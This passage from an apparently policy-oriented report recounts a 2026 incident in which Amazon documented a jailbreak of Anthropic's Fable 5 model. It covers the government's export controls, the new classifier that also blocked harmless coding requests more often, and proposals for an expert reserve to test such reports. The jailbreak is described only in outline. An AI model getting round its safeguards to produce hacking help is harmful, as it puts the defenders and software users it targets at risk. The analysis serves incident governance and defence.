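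Quartz (2026) reported that Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, represented the government in talks the next day. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

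The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) gives the same outline.

### What officials needed to know

To decide how dangerous the jailbreak was, officials needed answers to several technical questions. Some of the answers became public only after the order.

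| Question | Known or believed on 12 June | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Does the technique work? | Amazon had documented it and other companies had raised concerns | Anthropic confirmed that it worked |
| Does it give attackers anything new? | Anthropic said other models could do the same, but officials were not persuaded | Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including much weaker ones |
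| How much does it unlock? | The administration believed it opened up the model's full hacking abilities | Anthropic said it unlocked only routine defensive work |
| Can the developer fix it? | No fix was ready | A new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases |

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the administration's view of the jailbreak. An official also told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. That is a reasonable concern about Mythos, but a very capable model can have a minor flaw in its safeguards, and officials needed to know whether the jailbreak gave users the dangerous abilities.

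Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending their own software would normally ask. Another security expert, Alex Stamos, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

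Bessent, Lutnick and White House officials handled the decision. No public record shows that a government laboratory reproduced Amazon's result before they acted, and Rasser wrote in July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated it. The NSA had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so some government specialists may already have formed a view of the underlying model. CAISI tested the safeguards later, and the public knows the result mainly from Anthropic, which said CAISI found both sets "extraordinarily strong".

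Few of the experts involved were fully independent. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it was unlikely to want to sabotage the company, but it also develops its own AI models. Anthropic stood to lose customers, and it had shown Moussouris the report. Bessent therefore had no obvious neutral person to ask on the Thursday night, though these interests don't mean that anyone was wrong.

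### What a reserve could have added

Officials had roughly a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and the ultimatum, so a reserve that took two or three days to assemble would have arrived after the order. A small duty rota might have been fast enough, because this incident was unusually easy to test. Fable 5 was still open to the public, so two evaluators with ordinary accounts and a copy of Amazon's report could have tried the prompts on it and then on several older models. They would not have needed the model's weights or, unless officials had classified the report, a security clearance.

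By noon on Friday they might have been able to tell Bessent that weaker models produced the same exploit code. They could not have ruled out that a better version of the technique would unlock something worse, because ruling that out takes many more attempts. But even a partial answer would have supported a milder response, such as giving Anthropic a week to block the technique while the evaluators kept testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, lists other measures between doing nothing and a shutdown, including stronger safeguards overall and access only for users with verified identities.

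The evaluators' job would have become harder once the models were offline, because they would have needed Anthropic to give them access, and any foreign nationals among them would have needed government approval to use the model. Even so, a reserve could have helped during the following two weeks. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, while many AI security experts said no developer knew how to build them. A reservist with no stake in the outcome could have explained this to officials and helped them set a standard that Anthropic could meet. It is impossible to say how many of the 18 days this would have saved, because part of the delay was negotiation.

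Finding neutral reservists would have been difficult. Staff from Anthropic and Amazon could not have served, and staff from the other companies that had complained probably could not have either. Engineers at OpenAI and Google worked for competitors that might gain customers while Anthropic's best models were unavailable. They might seem eligible under the rule on the draft recruitment page, which mentions only matters tied to a volunteer's own employer. But the criminal law on conflicts of interest could still exclude them if the effect on their employers was direct and predictable. OPM's final rules should address employees of rival companies explicitly, so that an ethics official does not have to decide the point during an incident.

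It is also unclear whether the officials in charge could have called on the reserve. The draft page describes advice to the Defense Department, but the decision in June involved Commerce, Treasury and the White House. The order does not require OPM to consult Commerce (which houses CAISI), Treasury or the national cyber director about the reserve, although the phrase "Federal efforts" is broad enough to include them all. OPM could resolve this by letting any agency that leads the response to an AI incident request reservists.

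Better technical advice would not have resolved everything. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of trusted users that the officials had approved. Evaluators cannot tell from a model's answers whether a customer has ties to China. Officials who already distrusted the company after months of disputes might also have given little weight to reassuring test results.

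CNAS and Rasser propose permanent arrangements instead. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing the jailbreaks, trying them on other companies' models and rating their severity. The rating would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it works in long conversations and extended tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could copy it. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by industry.

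Permanent staff are the better choice for the first night of an incident like this one because they can start at once and already know whom to call. They would also have regular work. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the administration's request, and by August the NSA had a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A government that makes such judgements every few weeks needs evaluators on its payroll. Reservists would be more useful when several cases arrive at once, or when officials want a second opinion from outside the agency that did the first tests.

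Anthropic has since offered some of the access that outside testers would need. It promised to quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, provide computing power and assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators. Officials could ask Anthropic to extend those terms to reservists, and ask other developers to offer the same.

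OPM could also base the reserve's first exercise on the June events. At eight on a Thursday evening, an organiser would give four reservists an invented jailbreak report and access to several older models. By noon on Friday, the reservists would have to write one page for a Treasury official who has never used the models, explaining what the jailbreak lets users do, what they have not had time to test and what the official could do short of a shutdown.
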